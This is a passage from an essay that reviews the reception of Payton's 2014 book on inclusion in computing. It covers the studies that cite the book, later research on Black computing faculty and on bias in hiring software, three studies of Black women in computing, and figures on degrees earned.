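The book seems to have attracted little notice from scholars. The known mentions are an interview that NC State (2014) published soon after the book came out, lines in Payton's biographies, some radio interviews about diversity in technology, and a question in ETHW's oral history. In the oral history, Varma mentioned the book when asking how someone with Payton's technical background had become involved in educational work. Payton didn't discuss the book in her reply, but said her questions were less about education than about "equitable inclusion" and what the data show about it.

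No scholarly review of the book has been found, though one may exist, since old review pages can be hard to find online. Lecturers may also have assigned the book without publishing their reading lists.

### The paper that cites the book

At least one academic article cites the book. *Black Women Speak* (2021), a study of computing education by Rankin, Thomas and Erete, cites it twice, each time alongside other works. The first citation is for the general aim of making computing education inclusive, and the second is for the claim that research on marginalised groups needs an intersectional approach. The article does not quote the book or use its findings.

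Two of the three researchers, Rankin and Thomas, had already made the second claim in almost the same words in *The Intersectional Experiences of Black Women in Computing* (2020), where they supported it with five references, none of them to Payton. The 2021 version has six references, including her book. Rankin, Erete and colleagues made the claim again in *The Choice is Yours* (2024), but kept only two of the references and dropped hers. The researchers evidently knew the book and thought it relevant, but they added it to an argument they already had.

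The phrase "leveraging intersectionality" also appears in the 2021 and 2024 papers, but this is poor evidence of influence because the same researchers also write about leveraging food, video games and testimony.

### Payton's research after 2014

Payton kept working on the subject, often with Lynette Kvasny, who now publishes as Lynette Yarger. After a 2017 call for action on Black people in IT, the two of them and Anthony Pinter studied microaggressions, which are brief everyday slights, intended or not. NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges Facing Black Computing Faculty* (2018) describes their use of text-mining software on 135 articles published since 2010 in news outlets that cover higher education. Such software finds word patterns that help researchers sort documents by topic without coding every page by hand.

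The researchers found five topics: jobs and race, gender and race, family, tenure, and dialogue. They also reported a "service tax" on Black faculty, whom universities ask to sit on more hiring and diversity committees than their colleagues. Payton and her co-authors had described the same burden in 2005 from their own experience, and the newer study adds evidence from outside their own mentoring. However, the researchers analyzed what journalists and commentators wrote, so a topic can grow without any change in most departments, for example if an outlet runs ten articles on committee work after one well-known professor resigns. Payton said that isolation "likely contributes" to Black researchers leaving universities, but the researchers did not count departures.

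The abstract proposes two remedies: building the resilience of Black faculty and making institutions more supportive. In her 2020 interview with Varma, Payton emphasized the second more.

In 2019 Payton and Eleni Berki, a colleague in Finland, published *Countering the Negative Image of Women in Computing*. Summarizing its findings for Varma, Payton said that women in computing have to be almost exceptional. In the ETHW interview she recommended showing young people images of computing professionals who resemble them and offering support beyond coding lessons. Her own finding suggests that if those images show only prodigies, a girl with good but ordinary marks may decide that computing isn't for her.

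### Software that decides who is seen

In *Algorithmic equity in the hiring of underrepresented IT job candidates* (2020), Yarger, Payton and Bikalpa Neupane examined software that employers use to find and screen job candidates. Such software can misjudge people in the same way the professor in the lift story misjudged a student, but it can do so for every applicant to every company that buys it.

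Such a program may learn from a company's past decisions. If the company has mostly hired men from a few universities, the program can learn to prefer applicants with similar records, even without data on race or sex. Yarger, Payton and Neupane argued that well-meant algorithms are not neutral, that companies should audit them for unacceptable decisions, and that recruiters still need to use their own judgement. They also wanted designers to draw on feminist thinking about whom a system serves. Payton made a similar point to Varma when she said that fairness in AI is "not just a data problem". It also depends on who designs the system, who asks the questions and whom they exclude.

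An audit has to combine categories too. In this invented example, a program shortlists 200 of 1,000 applicants.

| Applicants | Number | Shortlisted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| Black men | 100 | 26 | 26% |
| White women | 360 | 78 | 21.7% |
| Black women | 40 | 2 | 5% |

The program shortlists 20 per cent each of men, women, Black applicants and white applicants. An auditor who checked sex and race separately would pass it, even though it shortlisted two Black women and a 20 per cent rate would have given eight.

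A gap of six people could be chance, and the plaintiff in *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* also lost because the numbers were small. But an auditor can test a program by submitting thousands of made-up applications that differ only in details suggesting race and sex, and checking whether the scores change. No court could test a foreman this way. In this respect bias in software may be easier to prove than bias in people, provided that the company lets someone test it.

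### Three studies of Black women in computing

Other researchers have since gathered evidence on the book's main claim, that race and gender need to be considered together. *Intersectionality in the narratives of black women in computing* (Yamaguchi and Burge, 2019) drew on two conferences, one in 2016 with 24 participants and one in 2017 with 80. Eleven women attended both, so there were 93 participants in total, most of them academics. Two other studies used interviews.

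| Study | Women | How the researchers found them | Method | Cites Payton's book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yamaguchi and Burge | 93 | Conferences for Black women in computing | Focus groups, surveys and observation | No |
| Rankin and Thomas | 14 | Referrals from other participants | Interviews | No |
| Rankin and colleagues | 24 | Referrals, starting from four women | Interviews | Yes |

These three confirmations are not independent, because Thomas co-wrote both interview studies and helped to run the 2017 conference with Yamaguchi and Burge. The two studies also almost certainly share an interviewee under different pseudonyms, since Lana in the 2020 article and Nicole in the 2021 article describe study groups in the same words.

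The largest study also has some connection to Payton, although it doesn't cite her. According to the conference report by Burge, Yamaguchi and Thomas (2017), in *Computing and Intersectionality*, she gave the dinner speech on the evening before the group discussions. She talked about health disparities and urged Black women to look after their mental health. Several participants praised that focus in their surveys, and self-care became a sub-theme of the 2019 article. Her speech may have influenced that finding more than her book influenced anything in the three studies.

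The women at the conferences objected to the label "underrepresented minorities". One said, "I'm not an URM, I'm a Black woman." They thought universities had used broad categories to report progress while recruiting mainly white women, and they wanted organisations to be held accountable for the number of Black women specifically. The clearest example came from a graduate student at a historically Black university. A count by race would have made her computer science department look like a model for the rest of the country, but all her computer science professors were men, and her mentor, a Black woman, worked in the engineering department.

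Her example supports the case for combined counts. The focus groups are weaker evidence that programmes for women fail Black women, because the researchers asked why such programmes "don't work" for Black women in computing, not whether they do. The 2017 groups also discussed themes that the 2016 meeting had already produced, in a one-hour session with 11 to 15 women in each group. Agreement under those conditions shows that the themes made sense to the participants, but it is a weak test of the themes.

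### What the interviews can and cannot show

The interviews show in more detail how exclusion happens. Jade, a graduate student, described an undergraduate programming project with three white men. They rejected her approach, so she went home and built the whole project herself. When it worked, one of them said it resembled something he had suggested. Camille had excellent grades, but her teachers told her that advanced high-school courses would be too hard. She got permission from a counsellor and took about 11 of the exams "to prove a point". Payton similarly remembered hearing peers describe her as the affirmative action candidate when she was a student.

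Jade didn't know whether the men had dismissed her because of her race or her sex. Rankin and colleagues argue that Black women often can't separate the two and that an intersectional analysis shouldn't try. That is reasonable as an account of her experience, because she had to deal with the men whatever their motives were. But a department that wants to prevent a repeat needs to know why they dismissed her. A programme for women in general might help Jade if the men would have ignored any woman, but it might not if they listened to white women. To find out, researchers would have to watch how similar groups treat white women and Black men, and none of the three studies included either.

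The 2021 article sometimes claims more than its interviews support. Its authors searched the transcripts for examples of oppression and for "sites of violence", a term they use for psychological and professional harm as well as physical harm. This is a good way to find examples, but it doesn't show how common they are. Taylor, an intern, had an Asian male colleague who kept challenging her leadership. The authors say the cause is unclear but still call the episode gendered racism. Another woman, Aaliyah, had a white teacher who mocked questions and left the windows open in winter. The whole class sat in the cold, but the authors count it as physical violence against her.

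The studies also disagree about historically Black colleges and universities. Women in both interview studies described these institutions as supportive, and described predominantly white universities as colder or hostile. Rankin and Thomas recommend that other universities learn from historically Black ones. However, Yamaguchi and Burge found that women reported unsupportive environments at every type of institution, including historically Black ones.

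Part of the difference may come from the stage of study at which the women attended each type of institution. Four of the 14 women in the 2020 study took a first degree at a historically Black institution and a graduate degree at a predominantly white one, so they were comparing undergraduate teaching with graduate school, which is often lonelier and more competitive for everyone. Jenny's experience allows a better comparison, because she changed institutions partway through a joint engineering programme. She found the second institution harder and its professors less interested, but wasn't sure whether they were awkward only with her or with students in general.

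The participants in all three studies were mostly women who had stayed in computing, so the studies offer little evidence about why others leave. Rankin and colleagues suggest that leaving the field may be a form of resistance. Their main example is Keisha, who left a master's programme after no professor invited her to join a lab. She went on to a master's in computing elsewhere and then a doctoral programme, so she was resisting one department and stayed in the field. Her story fits Payton's argument about retention well, since that department had recruited her and then lost her to another.

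The conference participants wanted organisations to hire and promote Black women, but they also put some of the responsibility on themselves, speaking of a duty to be the best. Rankin and colleagues reject that emphasis. They objected when Kennedy, a professor, advised younger women to "get thick skin", because this leaves the victims to manage the harm. Payton's 2020 remarks are closer to their view. Some participants in the 2019 study suggested that a department or adviser recruit several Black women together so that none of them is the only one, which would place less of the burden on the individual.

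### A dispute over method, and a classroom comparison

By 2024 researchers were arguing about what counts as intersectional work. *The Choice is Yours* separates studies of people who belong to several marginalised groups from "intersectional studies", which must also examine power and history, treat participants as experts and push for social justice. Payton's 2014 case for inclusion, which stresses talent and competitiveness, would probably not meet this definition.

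One of the researchers applies the distinction to her earlier teaching at Spelman College. About a third of the students in an introductory computing course were leaving by midterm. She and Thomas designed lessons that used recipes to explain algorithms (step-by-step procedures). Nobody withdrew from the classes that used the new lessons, not even students with a C or worse at midterm. She now regards this work as a study of an intersectional population, not an intersectional study.

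Yet this study is the closest this literature comes to testing Payton's suggestion that teachers start from what learners already know. The study was small, the instructor had helped to design the lessons, and she compared different classes from different academic terms. Students may also have noticed how much she wanted them to stay. Another college could repeat the study with several instructors and randomly assign sections to the recipe lessons.

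Rankin and colleagues have reasons to distrust conventional methods. Researchers often merge Black, Latina and Native American women into one group to get a large enough sample, and reviewers can dismiss testimony as unsubstantiated. But they also write that their accounts of their own lives "do not require validation by anyone". Readers can believe these accounts and still want a comparison before accepting a claim about causes. More studies, whether comparative or based on testimony, would help, because *Microtopia* (2025), a paper on girls from ethnic minorities and computer science, still describes research on women from different ethnic groups in the field as limited.

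### How many Black women earn computing degrees

Rankin and Thomas report that Black women received 1 per cent of the 28,884 bachelor's degrees in computing awarded in 2018, or about 290 degrees. The figure in the 2021 article is 4 per cent for computer science in 2019. Both cite the Taulbee Survey, an annual survey of North American computing departments, and the share can't have quadrupled in a year. The second figure is most likely a share of the degrees that went to women. Women earned roughly a fifth of computing degrees at the time, and 4 per cent of a fifth is 0.8 per cent, which rounds to the 1 per cent that Rankin and Thomas report.

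A third figure looks like a mistake. Yamaguchi and Burge write that Black women received 3.6 per cent of undergraduate computing degrees, 1.6 per cent of master's degrees and 1.2 per cent of doctorates. In 2017, Burge and colleagues had given the same three numbers for all Black graduates, including men, which fits the 1 per cent much better.

Black women are about 6 or 7 per cent of the US population, so 1 per cent is very low. But this doesn't prove that race and gender combine to produce an additional effect. If Black students earn 3.6 per cent of degrees and women earn a fifth, Black women would earn about 0.7 per cent even if the two shortages were unrelated. Showing a distinct effect requires evidence about how departments and employers treat people.

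Most of the 2018 graduates would have started college in about 2014, the year the book came out. Their numbers are a baseline for judging later progress. They don't measure how many Black women now work in computing, since some people enter the field with other degrees and some computing graduates leave it.
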